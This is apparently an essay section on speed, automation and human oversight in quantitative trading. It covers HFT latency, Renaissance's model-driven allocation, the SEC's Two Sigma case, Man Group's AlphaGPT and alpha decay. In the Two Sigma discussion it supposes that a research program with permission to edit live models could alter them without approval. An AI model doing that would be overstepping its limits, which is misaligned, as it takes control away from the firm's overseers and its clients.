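Trading firms save time by sending signals faster and by calculating faster. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and microwaves travel through air at nearly 300,000. Over 1,200 kilometres, roughly the distance from Chicago to the exchanges near New York, a signal takes about 6 milliseconds by fibre and 4 by microwave. Saving those 2 milliseconds is decisive when an opportunity lasts 7. Aquilina and colleagues also list undersea cables, space on the exchange's premises for a firm's own computers, and property on neighbouring rooftops as ways to gain speed.

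Firms speed up the calculation by moving it from software to hardware, often to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Data pass directly through these circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch and carry out instructions as an ordinary processor does. A firm can begin preparing its order while the exchange's message is still coming in.

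Suppose, for illustration, that such a chip completes a step every 4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and can do 1,000 multiplications per step.

| Calculation | Multiplications | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one price with a threshold | 0 | 4 nanoseconds |
| Forecast from 1,000 weighted features | 1,000 | 44 nanoseconds |
| Small neural network with a million weights | 1 million | 4 microseconds |
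| Large neural network with a billion weights | 1 billion | 4 milliseconds |

The second row takes one step to multiply and ten to add the results in pairs. Real chips vary a great deal, but a thousand times more weights still require roughly a thousand times more work.

In London in 2015, a firm that won by the median margin of 46 microseconds could perhaps have taken another 4 to run the small network and still won, though it would have lost some of the closest races. With the large network it would have lost every race in the study, which counted only races that finished within 500 microseconds. Rivals have become faster since then, so there is probably less time to run the small network now.

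A firm can avoid much of this trade-off by running the large model continuously in the background, as people suggested in online debates about trading agents. For example, the model could update a fast chip every 4 milliseconds with an instruction such as "if the future rises by one step, cancel the offer at $10.02 and buy anything below $10.03". When the future rises, the chip only has to compare numbers, so it reacts as quickly as the simplest rule in the table while using thresholds set by the large model. This resembles Drexler's menu of responses that planners prepare in advance. However, the instruction may be a few milliseconds out of date, and it covers only events that a person or model prepared for.

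### What forecasts are worth

The objection in those online debates, that strict latency limits leave no time for heavy machine learning, therefore holds for the last step before an order but not for high-frequency trading as a whole. The AFM's survey of Dutch firms had already weakened it by 2022, although most of the firms' models were probably light by the standards of modern AI, since many had to forecast over very short periods.

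The London data show how much a better forecast could earn. In FTSE 100 races, dealers lost about 1.9 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the value traded. Outside races, they earned 3.29 basis points on the spread but lost 3.15 as prices moved against them in the next ten seconds, leaving about 0.15. If a forecast let a dealer avoid a tenth of that 3.15 loss without losing customers, the profit would roughly triple. Races account for about 31% of the total loss from such price moves, so most of the loss comes from trades where being a few microseconds faster doesn't help much. In those trades, a dealer does better by guessing whether the next buyer knows something the dealer doesn't.

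This estimate depends on what counts as a race. Under the researchers' most inclusive definition, a window of 3 milliseconds, races made up 44% of volume in FTSE 100 shares. Some trading that looks like competition between forecasts may be competition on speed over a longer window.

Large trading firms are investing in machine-learning forecasts. XTX Markets, a London firm that says it trades on such forecasts of prices, announced in January 2025 that it would invest more than €1 billion in data centres in Finland. Hudson River Trading, a New York firm that grew up in high-frequency trading, has a group that trains deep-learning models on market data. A rule that compares a price with a threshold needs no data centre, so these firms must expect models that need more computing to be profitable. But the computers may be used mainly for training, or for forecasts over minutes and days, and neither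 firm publishes how long its live models take to react. Their profits don't show whether speed or intelligence matters more either, since both firms also have fast systems.

Because high-frequency traders compete on speed, they do their elaborate reasoning in advance rather than in the last microseconds before an order. This gives them no reason to make the trading program more autonomous, since every extra option would slow it down. If autonomy is useful in trading, the benefit should appear in the slower work of choosing models, features and thresholds.

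### Taking away the speed prize

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) describes two ways exchanges can change their rules so that a small lead in speed is worth little.

An asymmetric speed bump delays only the orders that might trade against a stale quote. If buy orders wait 1,000 microseconds and cancellations are not delayed, the trader who posted the $10.02 offer can withdraw it even when a rival is 900 microseconds faster.

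A frequent batch auction collects all orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then trades them together at a single price. If the news arrives 30 milliseconds into the interval, the owner has 70 milliseconds left to cancel. A rival that is 10 microseconds faster gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even then, several rivals would want the same 100 shares and would bid against one another until the price came close to $10.05.

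The auction would also change what makes a good program. The large network in the table takes 4 milliseconds, which would fit comfortably into most of the interval, so firms could use more computation on each order. Today's fastest programs are simple partly because of exchange rules, so their simplicity doesn't establish a general rule about what wins when machines compete.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. But exchanges have a reason to hesitate, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data feeds. In the model by Budish, Lee and Shim, the first exchange to remove the reward for speed would win business, but its competitors could copy it, and all of them would then lose the income from selling speed, so each may prefer to leave things as they are.

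Experiments with slowing trading have been modest. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay applies to everybody, but IEX can reprice certain waiting orders without it, so their prices can change before a faster trader reaches them. IEX has stayed in business, but with only a few per cent of US share trading.

In Canada, the Alpha exchange adopted an asymmetric delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. The exchange drew orders from small investors, which dealers like because small investors rarely know more than dealers do. Researchers disagree about whether this made trading on Canada's other exchanges more expensive. In 2020, US regulators rejected Cboe's proposal for an asymmetric delay on its EDGA exchange because Cboe hadn't shown that the rule would treat traders fairly.

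Taiwan's stock exchange went the other way in March 2020, switching from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. Its auctions had served a large market for years, so the design can work at scale, but they were much slower than the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues propose. No major stock market has yet made auctions that fast its main way of trading.

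## Who does what at a leading quantitative trading firm?

Much of the skill at a quantitative trading firm, one that trades on statistical models, goes into the slower work before any order. For example, a researcher might suspect that when a carmaker reports unexpectedly strong sales, the shares of its parts suppliers rise over the next few days. Before the firm can trade on this, somebody has to obtain years of sales reports, build a model and run a backtest, which simulates what the trades would have earned on past data. Colleagues then review the work, and the firm decides how much money to risk.

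| Step | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Propose the link between carmakers and suppliers | Search for other patterns in the data |
| Data | Decide which records to buy and trust | Collect, clean and match them |
| Model building | Choose the inputs and the type of model | Fit the weights |
| Backtest | Design the test and set the pass mark | Simulate thousands of past trades |
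| Review | Question the reasoning and read the code | Run standard statistical checks |
| Capital allocation | Set the most that the strategy may use | Divide it among shares, often many times a day |
| Deployment | Approve the version that goes live | Install it and log later changes |
| Execution | Deal with unusual orders and breakdowns | Split orders and send them |
| Monitoring | Decide whether to shrink or stop the strategy | Compare live results with the backtest and enforce risk limits |

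No leading firm publishes a complete account of its process, so the division of work described here is a composite drawn from company statements, court cases, regulators' findings and books. Firms differ most over who moves the money and how freely people may interfere once a model is live.

### How Renaissance lets a program move money

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has the most famous record in quantitative trading. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the average return of its Medallion fund at 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018.

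According to Zuckerman, the firm's researchers in the late 1990s looked for odd patterns in prices, checked that each was statistically strong and persistent, and only then looked for an explanation. People still ran the search, but they no longer insisted on an explanation and might trade on a strong pattern without one, unless it seemed absurd. Man Numeric, a quantitative arm of the asset manager Man Group, is stricter. Its senior portfolio manager Ziang Fang says in AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT* that every idea must have a clear economic rationale.

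Medallion also combined its signals in a single trading model, whereas many other firms give each team its own strategy and capital. The program weighed each signal against the rest, calculated a target portfolio, and looked for substitutes during the day if some trades didn't go through. Capital could therefore move between ideas without people meeting to decide. Drexler's split between fast tactics and slow strategy leaves open whether people or machines should make these allocations. At Renaissance a machine makes them, which supports Branwen's side.

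This evidence is limited, though. The program could only buy and sell, while people decided which signals to add and how large the fund should be. Renaissance has kept Medallion to roughly $10 billion by paying out profits, because larger trades would push prices further against it. The firm also hired exceptional scientists, so outsiders can't tell how much of the return came from the single model. Firms that divide their capital among dozens of separate teams have also survived the same competition.

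Legal documents can obscure who makes trading decisions. In 2014, a US Senate subcommittee examined options that Deutsche Bank and Barclays had sold to Renaissance and other hedge funds. The banks held the underlying shares, and the funds said they only made "suggestions" about trades. But according to the magazine Financial Advisor, the subcommittee concluded that Renaissance's computers ordered the trades and the banks carried them out automatically within milliseconds. The banks had no more control over the trades than a committee has over allocations when it approves every one a model proposes.

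The same options gave Renaissance some protection from its own models. A barrier option of this kind ends when the account behind it has lost a set amount, and the bank bears any loss beyond that. Peter Brown, then Renaissance's co-chief executive, said in a statement for the hearing that many institutions had failed "after putting too much trust in their models", according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance avoided more than $6 billion tax, senators say*. Brown had a reason to stress safety, since the senators suspected that the options had helped Renaissance avoid more than $6 billion in tax. Even so, the barrier did limit Renaissance's losses, and the trading program couldn't change it.

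### When people overrule the model

Simons used to say that Renaissance never overrode its computer, because nobody can simulate whether the boss would have come in one morning and changed his mind. A backtest measures the model alone, so if a manager sometimes cancels trades, the firm is running a process it hasn't tested.

Another reason is that the advantage on each trade is small. Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who later led the firm with Brown, told a friend that Renaissance was right on 50.75% of its trades. If each trade wins or loses $1, the average gain is 1.5 cents, while the result of any single trade varies by about $1. Over 100,000 independent trades, the expected profit is $1,500 with a standard deviation of about $316, so an overall loss is very unlikely.

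Suppose a manager vetoes ten of those trades a day. Checking whether the vetoed trades had the usual 1.5-cent advantage or none, at the ordinary standard of two standard errors, would take nearly 18,000 vetoes, or about seven years, so the manager would get almost no useful feedback. Real trades differ in size and aren't independent, but the problem remains whenever a firm earns very little on each of very many trades.

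Simons's rule covered individual trades, so he could still change how much money the model could use. In August 2007, several quantitative funds sold similar shares at the same time, and Medallion lost about a fifth of its value within days. According to Zuckerman, colleagues wanted to trust the system, but Simons ordered smaller positions, reasoning that the firm could buy again later if he was wrong. Prices soon recovered, so the sales probably cost the fund money, though Medallion still finished the year up more than 80%.

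Borrowing explains much of his caution. A simple fund with $1 of capital and $6 of shares has borrowed $5. If the shares lose 20 cents, the fund has 80 cents of capital and $5.80 of shares, and a further fall of 14% would wipe it out. To get back to the original ratio, the fund has to sell $1 of shares into a falling market. A program could follow that rule on its own. A person might add the judgment that the market no longer resembles the data on which the firm tested its model, which is difficult to write as a rule in advance.

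People can also be wrong about that. Jane Street, a New York firm that mainly trades its own money, combines automated trading with traders who have much more discretion than Simons allowed. In *Going Infinite* (2023), Michael Lewis describes how they traded on the 2016 US presidential election. They gathered results faster than the television networks, saw that Donald Trump was likely to win, and bet that share prices would fall. Prices fell but then rebounded, turning a gain of about $300 million into a loss of about the same size.

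The traders had good data but a poor theory of how the market would react. This was one night at one firm, however, and Jane Street reported more than $20 billion in net trading revenue for 2024. Evidently, a firm that gives people more discretion can still be among the most profitable.

### What secretive firms let slip

XTX Markets, a London firm, says it forecasts the prices of more than 50,000 instruments. It has roughly 250 staff, or one for every 200 instruments, so people can't be choosing individual prices and must instead work on the models, data and computers. Hudson River Trading recruits "algorithm developers" to research and run automated strategies, which suggests that the people who design a strategy also look after it. Neither firm publishes how it allocates capital, how often staff intervene in live trading, or how much of the search for new signals is automatic.

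Outsiders learn about such firms mostly from their recruiting, marketing and disputes. In 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge-fund firm Millennium and two of its own former traders, alleging that the traders had taken a valuable strategy with them. A lawyer revealed at a hearing that the strategy involved Indian options. If two people could rebuild it elsewhere, it was probably an idea they understood rather than something stored in the weights of a large neural network. This inference rests only on one side's allegations, and the parties settled before a trial.

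These sources are biased in opposite directions. Marketing emphasizes successful technology and careful supervision, while lawsuits and enforcement cases focus on problems. Routine work at a firm like Hudson River Trading leaves no public record. Zuckerman had to rely heavily on interviews with current and former insiders, and much of what he describes at Renaissance is decades old.

### Who could change Two Sigma's models

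One enforcement case shows the deployment step in unusual detail. Two Sigma, a New York hedge-fund firm, uses many forecasting models to decide which securities to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025, it settled US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over weak control of those models. The SEC's order, as described in its announcement (Newsfile, *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities in its Investment Models*), found that employees had recognized vulnerabilities in certain models in or before March 2019, but that the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models.

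Two Sigma repaid affected clients $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. Investment Executive reported that the firm didn't admit or deny the findings. Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of SEC enforcement, said, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer."

In September 2025, the SEC sued the researcher, Jian Wu. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (SEC, 2025) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly altered at least fourteen models he had created or helped create. The SEC alleges that he told the firm the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes made them effectively copy those of other Two Sigma models. Prosecutors also charged him with fraud and money laundering. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that they accuse him of earning $23.5 million through the scheme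 and regard him as a fugitive. No court had tested these allegations when the charges became public.

A firm will underestimate its risk if it doesn't know that one of its models copies another's forecast. Suppose two models each earn $1,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If they are independent, together they earn $2,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of about $14,100. If one is a copy of the other, the average is the same but the standard deviation is $20,000. A firm that treats the copy as independent will hold too much of whatever the shared forecast favours. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma's clients ended up with amounts and concentrations of securities that the firm hadn't intended.

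The danger in this case came from a person with a financial motive and enough access to alter live models without approval, not from models acting on their own. Reviewing a model before it goes live doesn't help much if its author can alter it afterwards. By the SEC's dates, the firm had known about the vulnerabilities for more than two and a half years before the first alleged change.

This makes it harder to say who sets a system's limits. Two Sigma could name the people officially in charge of its models, but if the SEC is right, someone else partly controlled them for almost two years. A research program with permission to edit live models could do the same. Whether it would is uncertain, but in both cases the defence is that whoever proposes a change shouldn't be able to put it live alone.

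### Language models as research staff

Firms have recently begun handing parts of their research to large language models. The best-documented example is Man Group's AlphaGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (July 2025) reported that the system looks for ideas in data, writes code for possible strategies and tests them on historical prices. Nearly everything known about its performance comes from Man Group.

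In November 2025, Man Group published a description of its system, which Matt of the AI Street newsletter summarized. One part of the system proposes hypotheses, another turns them into code that works with the firm's research software, and a third checks statistical significance, risk and economic sense. Together, these parts cover most of the table's first five steps.

The introduction to AI Street's interview with Fang says that AlphaGPT proposes signals, writes the code and runs the backtests before any person sees the output. Fang says that people "review every step" and that developers read the code line by line before the firm uses it. Both accounts can be true if AlphaGPT completes a first draft and people then review the log where it records its reasons for each decision. In Drexler's terms, people would then have moved from participating in the research to judging its results.

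Fang also says that AlphaGPT must state a hypothesis before it sees any results and can't reverse the signal afterwards. If the carmaker idea fails, for example, the system can't switch to betting that suppliers' shares fall after good news. The rule matters more as ideas become easier to generate. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless signals and the pass mark is a backtested profit two standard errors above zero, about 23 will pass by luck. At three standard errors, only one or two will.

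Man Group says that AlphaGPT's signals meet the same thresholds as human research, but those thresholds may be too lenient for AlphaGPT. At the same threshold, a system that tries ten times as many ideas will have ten times as many pass by luck, unless its ideas are better. Man Group acknowledges this danger and relies on validation checks and human review to control it.

Language models also pose a problem that a regression fitted to old prices doesn't. If a model's training text runs up to 2025, it includes accounts of how the crash of March 2020 ended. When the model proposes a strategy and tests it on 2020 prices, some of its apparent foresight may come from those accounts. Fang lists this "lookahead bias" among the problems his team met. Stating the hypothesis before the test doesn't solve it, because the hypothesis may come from hindsight. Trading on new data is a cleaner test but takes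 much longer.

Fang tested AlphaGPT on data his researchers had already studied. He says it worked much faster and found ideas they had missed. He also says a reader probably couldn't tell its signals from human ones except by their more consistent formatting, but that nuanced research still needs judgment and intuition that the models can't fully replace. The interview gives no figures for how well the signals performed after they went live.

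By June 2026, Man Group had gone further. Antoine Forterre, its finance and operations chief, told an industry conference that agents search 40 years of data for predictors of performance alongside human researchers, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). Other agents reduce information about companies to a few key questions. He said this cuts the time for such analysis by 80%, with people still in the loop. The company also announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic to use its Claude model in the steps between raw data and investment decisions.

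Balyasny Asset Management, a firm with about 180 investment teams, reports similar gains. About 95% of its teams use its AI research platform, and one tool cut the time needed to work out what a central bank speech might mean for the economy from two days to about 30 minutes. OpenAI, which sells Balyasny the model, published these figures in a customer story, *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026). The figures cover use of the platform and time saved, but not whether Balyasny's investments did better.

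One Balyasny agent continuously updates the probability that announced mergers will go through. Suppose a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company whose shares trade at $47 and would fall to $35 if the deal collapsed. Buying at $47 breaks even on average if the deal has an 80% chance of closing. If a new regulatory filing leads the agent to raise its estimate to 90%, the expected value of a share rises to $48.50, which is $1.50 above its price. The agent's official role is to inform a human's decision, but a manager who buys whenever the estimate is above break-even is in practice letting the agent choose the trades.

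### Proposing a trade and paying for it

The firms are much more cautious about committing capital. Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, said that its agents had produced their own profitable ideas but that human committees still vet them before any are traded, according to WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI*. Fang likewise says that a signal goes live only after it passes the investment committee's thresholds, and that monitoring tools then compare its live results with the research. Bridgewater Associates, another large hedge-fund firm, has a $2 billion fund that relies on AI, though people decided to set it up. Its chief executive said in March 2025 that the fund's excess returns were unrelated to those of the firm's human investors.

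Branwen's Amdahl's law argument now applies to research as well as to orders. Suppose an idea takes three days of research and one day of review. If a machine makes the research almost instant, the firm can process ideas at most four times as fast, because review still takes a day. The committee and the people reading code become the bottleneck, and the firm has a motive to automate their work too.

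Firms have less reason to skip review of a slow signal than in a race for a stale quote. If a signal's profits halve every year as rivals find the same pattern, a week of review costs only about 1.3% of its lifetime profits. That is a small loss, especially compared with the cost of trading on a mistake.

The volume of signals is a better argument for removing people. If AlphaGPT can produce hundreds of plausible signals a month and a committee can examine only twenty properly, the firm must ignore most of them, hire more reviewers or review each one less carefully. Money also limits the number of signals, since Fang says the language models are expensive to run.

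More automation could also make firms' ideas less distinctive. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a university commentary, argues that dozens of funds using the same two or three underlying models and the same data will end up in the same positions. Fang, however, says a language model can find angles his colleagues miss, because people who work together start to think alike. Both could be right, since a model that broadens one firm's thinking might still give its rivals similar suggestions.

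Committees could keep their formal authority while their reviews become perfunctory. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports that Man Group has approved several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals for live trading. It would be more useful to know what share the committee rejected, and whether that share has fallen as AlphaGPT's output has grown.

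## How do strategies get replaced when markets adapt?

A signal that passes an investment committee doesn't earn money forever. Its excess return, which traders call alpha, shrinks when rivals find the same pattern or the firm puts too much money behind it. Traders call this alpha decay, and firms that last have to keep replacing their strategies because of it. For the debate about agents, it matters whether that replacement requires anything that wants to survive.

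### Two views of competition in markets

Under the efficient markets hypothesis, prices incorporate all information rationally and at once, so a strategy based on public information can beat the market only by luck, and there is no alpha to decay. But in 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if nobody could profit from research, nobody would pay for it, and prices could not absorb the information.

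In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), the finance scholar Andrew Lo argued that markets adjust through evolution rather than instantly. In his account, investors use rules of thumb that have worked well enough instead of working out the best possible decision, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, and they revise those rules when they stop working. Habits that psychologists count as irrational, such as a strong dislike of losses, may be rules that suited an earlier setting. A market's efficiency then depends on how many traders are competing and how much profit is available, so a strategy can become less profitable as rivals enter and recover after they leave.

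That recovery helps distinguish the two hypotheses, since market efficiency gives no reason to expect an old profit to return. Lo's hypothesis is otherwise hard to test. He calls it qualitative, and it fits both fast and slow alpha decay because it doesn't predict a speed.

### Capital as population

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer had already worked out some of the missing mathematics while at Prediction Company, a trading firm he helped found. His paper *Market force, ecology, and evolution* compares a strategy to a species and the strategy's capital to the species' population. Capital allocation corresponds to natural selection, and the invention of new strategies corresponds to mutation.

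Market impact limits how much money can profitably follow a strategy, because buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down. In Farmer's model, an order changes the logarithm of the price by the order's size divided by λ, which measures how easily the market absorbs trades. If λ is $1 billion, buying $10 million of a share raises its price by about 1%, and selling the shares later pushes it back down, so the round trip costs about $100,000. A $20 million order moves the price by 2% and costs about $400,000. This cost grows with the square of the order's size, while the gain from a pattern grows only in proportion to it, so beyond some size more money lowers the profit. Farmer calls the most profitable size the strategy's carrying capacity. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) likewise concludes that market impact limits how much capital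 any strategy can support.

A hypothetical strategy returns 20% a year when it is tiny, loses 5 percentage points of return for every $1 billion invested, and costs 5% of its capital a year to run.

| Capital | Return before costs | Return after costs | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 17.5% | 12.5% | $62.5 million |
| $1.5 billion | 12.5% | 7.5% | $112.5 million |
| $2.5 billion | 7.5% | 2.5% | $62.5 million |
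| $3 billion | 5% | 0% | $0 |
| $4 billion | 0% | −5% | −$200 million |

If the owner keeps reinvesting the profits, the strategy grows towards $3 billion, where no profit is left to reinvest. An owner who understands market impact would stop at $1.5 billion, where the return after costs is half of the original 15%. Farmer derives the same halving for any isolated price pattern that a single trader exploits for maximum profit, so one such trader doesn't make the market efficient.

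Farmer, writing from experience, says that even the best traders can easily misjudge the right size by a factor of two. An owner who aimed for $1.5 billion but invested $3 billion would earn nothing.

Competition can have the same effect even if no firm makes a mistake. Suppose several firms run the strategy and each invests the amount that maximises its own profit. Two firms would invest $1 billion each and make $100 million in total, while nine would invest $300 million each and make only $40.5 million in total. In general, N firms reduce the return to 1/(N + 1) of its original level. (Farmer's paper prints 1/N, but that doesn't follow from his equations.) All of the firms would earn more if they agreed to invest less, and Farmer compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that competition also hurts trend followers, although many traders believe that a trend strategy gains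 when others use it.

Capital also takes time to build up. Starting from $100 million and reinvesting all its profit, the strategy in the table would need about 22 years to reach $1.5 billion and another 15 to reach $2.7 billion. Outside investors can greatly speed this up, but Farmer still estimates that markets take years to decades to become efficient.

### Strategies that live off one another

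A strategy's profit also depends on what other traders are doing. In Farmer's model, simple value investors buy shares that look cheap, which leaves a short-run pattern in prices. Trend followers can exploit this pattern by buying shares that have just risen. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with both groups and noise traders, who trade largely at random. Each strategy's wealth rises and falls with its returns.

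When wealth is divided in one particular way among trend followers, value investors and noise traders, all three strategies earn 2.05% a year, barely more than the 2% from holding the stock. Near that point, a strategy's return falls as its share of the wealth grows. An extra percentage point of the total wealth lowers the annual return by about 0.19 points for trend followers, 0.11 for value investors and 0.01 for noise traders. A strategy's growth also raises the returns of the other two, because it creates an inefficiency for them to exploit.

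Wealth didn't settle at that division because luck moved it around too much. After 200 simulated years, the shares were often more than 20% away from the balance point, and making capital chase returns faster barely helped. Scholl and colleagues explain why with a short calculation using the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An investor would need about 400 years of results to be confident, at two standard deviations, that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 is better than one with 0.5.

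These drifts in wealth distort prices. In one simulated history, the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value. The worst disruptions came when value investors had just lost a lot of money while trend followers were rich. None of the three trading rules changed, so shifts of capital can disturb a market even when every program keeps trading the same way. The percentages come from a toy model and aren't estimates for real markets.

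### How quickly returns fade

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that academic studies had linked to future share returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less than in the original study's data between the end of that data and publication, and 58% less after publication. A 10% annual return would thus have fallen to about 7.4% and then 4.2%.

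McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, in which researchers mistake chance patterns for real ones. They attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, returns fell most for the variables that had looked most profitable, and they were higher in portfolios of shares that are risky to hold or hard to trade, where market impact would deter arbitrageurs.

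Newer work suggests that AI is speeding up the decay, but the evidence is weaker. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, put the half-life of a trading signal at 18 months, down from five to seven years before AI. Their formula is

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

θ (theta) is the rate at which a signal would fade without AI, and δ (delta) is the extra fading that AI causes. The model assumes θ is 0.012 a month, which alone gives a half-life of 58 months. To shorten that to 18 months, δ has to be about 0.027, more than twice θ. The value of δ comes from assumptions about how many institutions use AI (70%) and how similar those institutions' signals are (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1). The tests of the model use simulated portfolios and returns, and nobody has observed an 18-month half-life in a market.

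*AlphaAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to search for trading signals, and reports results on real shares over five years of the CSI 500, an index of Chinese companies. It measures each signal by the correlation between its forecasts and the returns that followed. This correlation fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to almost zero for a standard library of signals, a common technical indicator and a set of signals from an older automated search method. Fifteen signals that the new system found held up. The system's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the language model may already have known something about how the period turned out. They attribute much of the older signals' decline to crowding, but the decline alone can't establish that.

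*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) fitted a decay curve to returns and, in an earlier draft, interpreted departures from it as crowding. The revision drops that interpretation because falling returns don't identify their cause. Returns can also fall because a strategy launched after an unusually strong period for its type. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), such strategies later suffered average declines of more than 3%, while those launched after the weakest periods improved slightly. The number of competing launches in the same year, a rough measure of crowding, had no clear direct effect on average.

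There is good evidence that published patterns lose much of their value, but the claim that AI has shortened their lifespan by two-thirds or more is based on a model.

### August 2007

Crowding can also hurt everyone in a trade within days. In the week of August 6, 2007, when Medallion was losing heavily, many other quantitative stock funds had unprecedented losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30%. Khandani and Lo investigated these losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), using hedge-fund data and a simulated strategy that buys recent losers and sells recent winners.

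The simulation links the August 2007 crisis to alpha decay. The strategy's average daily return, before costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To maintain their earlier returns, funds had to borrow more, which left them less able to survive a bad week. Without borrowing, the strategy would have lost about 6.9% over the three days from August 7 and regained 5.9% on August 10. With $8 of positions for every dollar of capital, the three-day loss would have been more than a quarter of the capital.

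Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or trading desk had to sell its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Suppose two funds both own cheap shares and have bet against expensive ones, which protects them from a fall in the whole market. When the first fund closes its positions, it sells the cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones. This pushes the cheap shares down and the expensive ones up, so the second fund loses on both sides without any news about the companies. If its lenders then make it close its positions too, the losses spread to a third fund.

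In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated two such sales, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of August 1 and the other running from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. They also point to funds reducing their borrowing through July and market makers temporarily withdrawing capital from August 8. They inferred this from simulations and trading data, without access to the seller's books, so the forced sale remains a hypothesis, though a good one.

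The rebound fits poorly with the idea that markets select the fittest strategies, because a fund that gave up on the evening of August 9 abandoned its strategy just before that strategy's best day in years.

### Cutting, retraining and closing

Firms seldom publish their rules for retiring strategies, but they have three basic options. They can retrain a strategy on newer data, which helps if the pattern has shifted but not if it has disappeared. They can cut its capital, which suits a strategy that has grown too large. In the invented case, halving the $3 billion would raise profit from zero to $112.5 million, provided that no rival replaced the withdrawn capital. Or they can close the strategy once its losses pass a threshold.

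A loss threshold is easy to automate but often leads to mistakes. Suppose two strategies have yearly results with a standard deviation of 10%, but one earns 10% a year on average and the other earns nothing. If a firm closes any strategy as soon as it has lost 10% of its starting capital, in the first year it will close about 32% of the worthless strategies and 9% of the good ones. If it tightens the threshold to 5%, it will close about 62% of the worthless ones but also 32% of the good ones.

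Better evidence can take a long time to gather. By Farmer's rule, if a strategy's average yearly return is S times its standard deviation, its results after t years will be about S√t standard deviations above what luck would produce. A good strategy with S = 1 needs four years to reach two standard deviations. A very fast strategy with S = 10, which makes small gains on a huge number of trades, needs about two weeks. Firms can therefore judge fast strategies by their results, but have to judge slow ones partly by whether the reasoning behind them still makes sense.

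Multi-manager funds apply the same method to groups of people. They divide their capital among many teams, move money away from those that lose, and close some of them. Balyasny, for example, has about 180 teams. The fund can outlive any one team, but a closed team doesn't disappear as a deleted program does, because its members can take their methods to a rival.

### Adapting without wanting to survive

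None of the trading programs in these examples tracks whether it will still exist next year. The Avellaneda–Stoikov formula has no term for being switched off, and the trend followers in the simulation by Scholl and colleagues use the same rule whether they are rich or nearly broke. The population of strategies can still adapt to the market, because capital moves towards strategies that have made money and away from those that haven't.

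This weakens the argument that competition must produce autonomous agents. If a bounded program stops making money, its firm can replace it with another bounded program that is no more autonomous. Farmer describes his own firm, Prediction Company, similarly. Its computers made all its trading decisions "without human intervention", using programs that people had developed by trial and error.

The inference is sound, but markets adapt very slowly through the movement of capital alone. It took decades in the invented case, and in the simulation it hadn't settled after two centuries. Real markets have changed much faster. While the price gaps between Chicago and New York were getting shorter, people were designing faster systems rather than waiting for the slow ones to go broke. Farmer calls financial innovation Lamarckian because traders see a need and invent something to meet it. So strategies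 can be replaced without having goals of their own, but most of the useful variation comes from people deliberately designing new ones.

### Is the firm the agent?

A natural objection is that the trading firm has been an autonomous agent all along. It clearly qualifies under the five questions, since it also rewrites its own methods and decides how much capital each program gets. If so, the long contest between bounded programs was really between persistent, profit-seeking firms that used them as tools, and it can't show that bounded systems would win on their own.

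The objection is right about firms, but it does little to weaken Drexler's argument, because he always expected people to set the goals for bounded services. A firm is also less single-minded than a single piece of software with the same goal, and outsiders have ways to stop it. Its employees have interests of their own and can quit or report it, its investors can take their money out, and courts can fine it. The trading record is therefore good evidence that organisations of people can compete using bounded programs, but it isn't evidence of what would happen without the people.

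Automated research makes the objection more serious, because software can already do most of the firm's loop. Man Group's AlphaGPT proposes and tests signals, Medallion's program moves capital between signals, and a loss threshold can close a strategy automatically. *AgonAlpha* (2026) describes software that searches for signals by building on earlier ones. One entry in its catalogue takes the previous signal, subtracts another with a weight of 0.06 and tightens the risk controls. In Farmer's analogy this is mutation with inheritance, and the software does it without waiting for a researcher. A firm that combined these parts would have a system that invents, funds and retires strategies for years, by means its makers didn't list.

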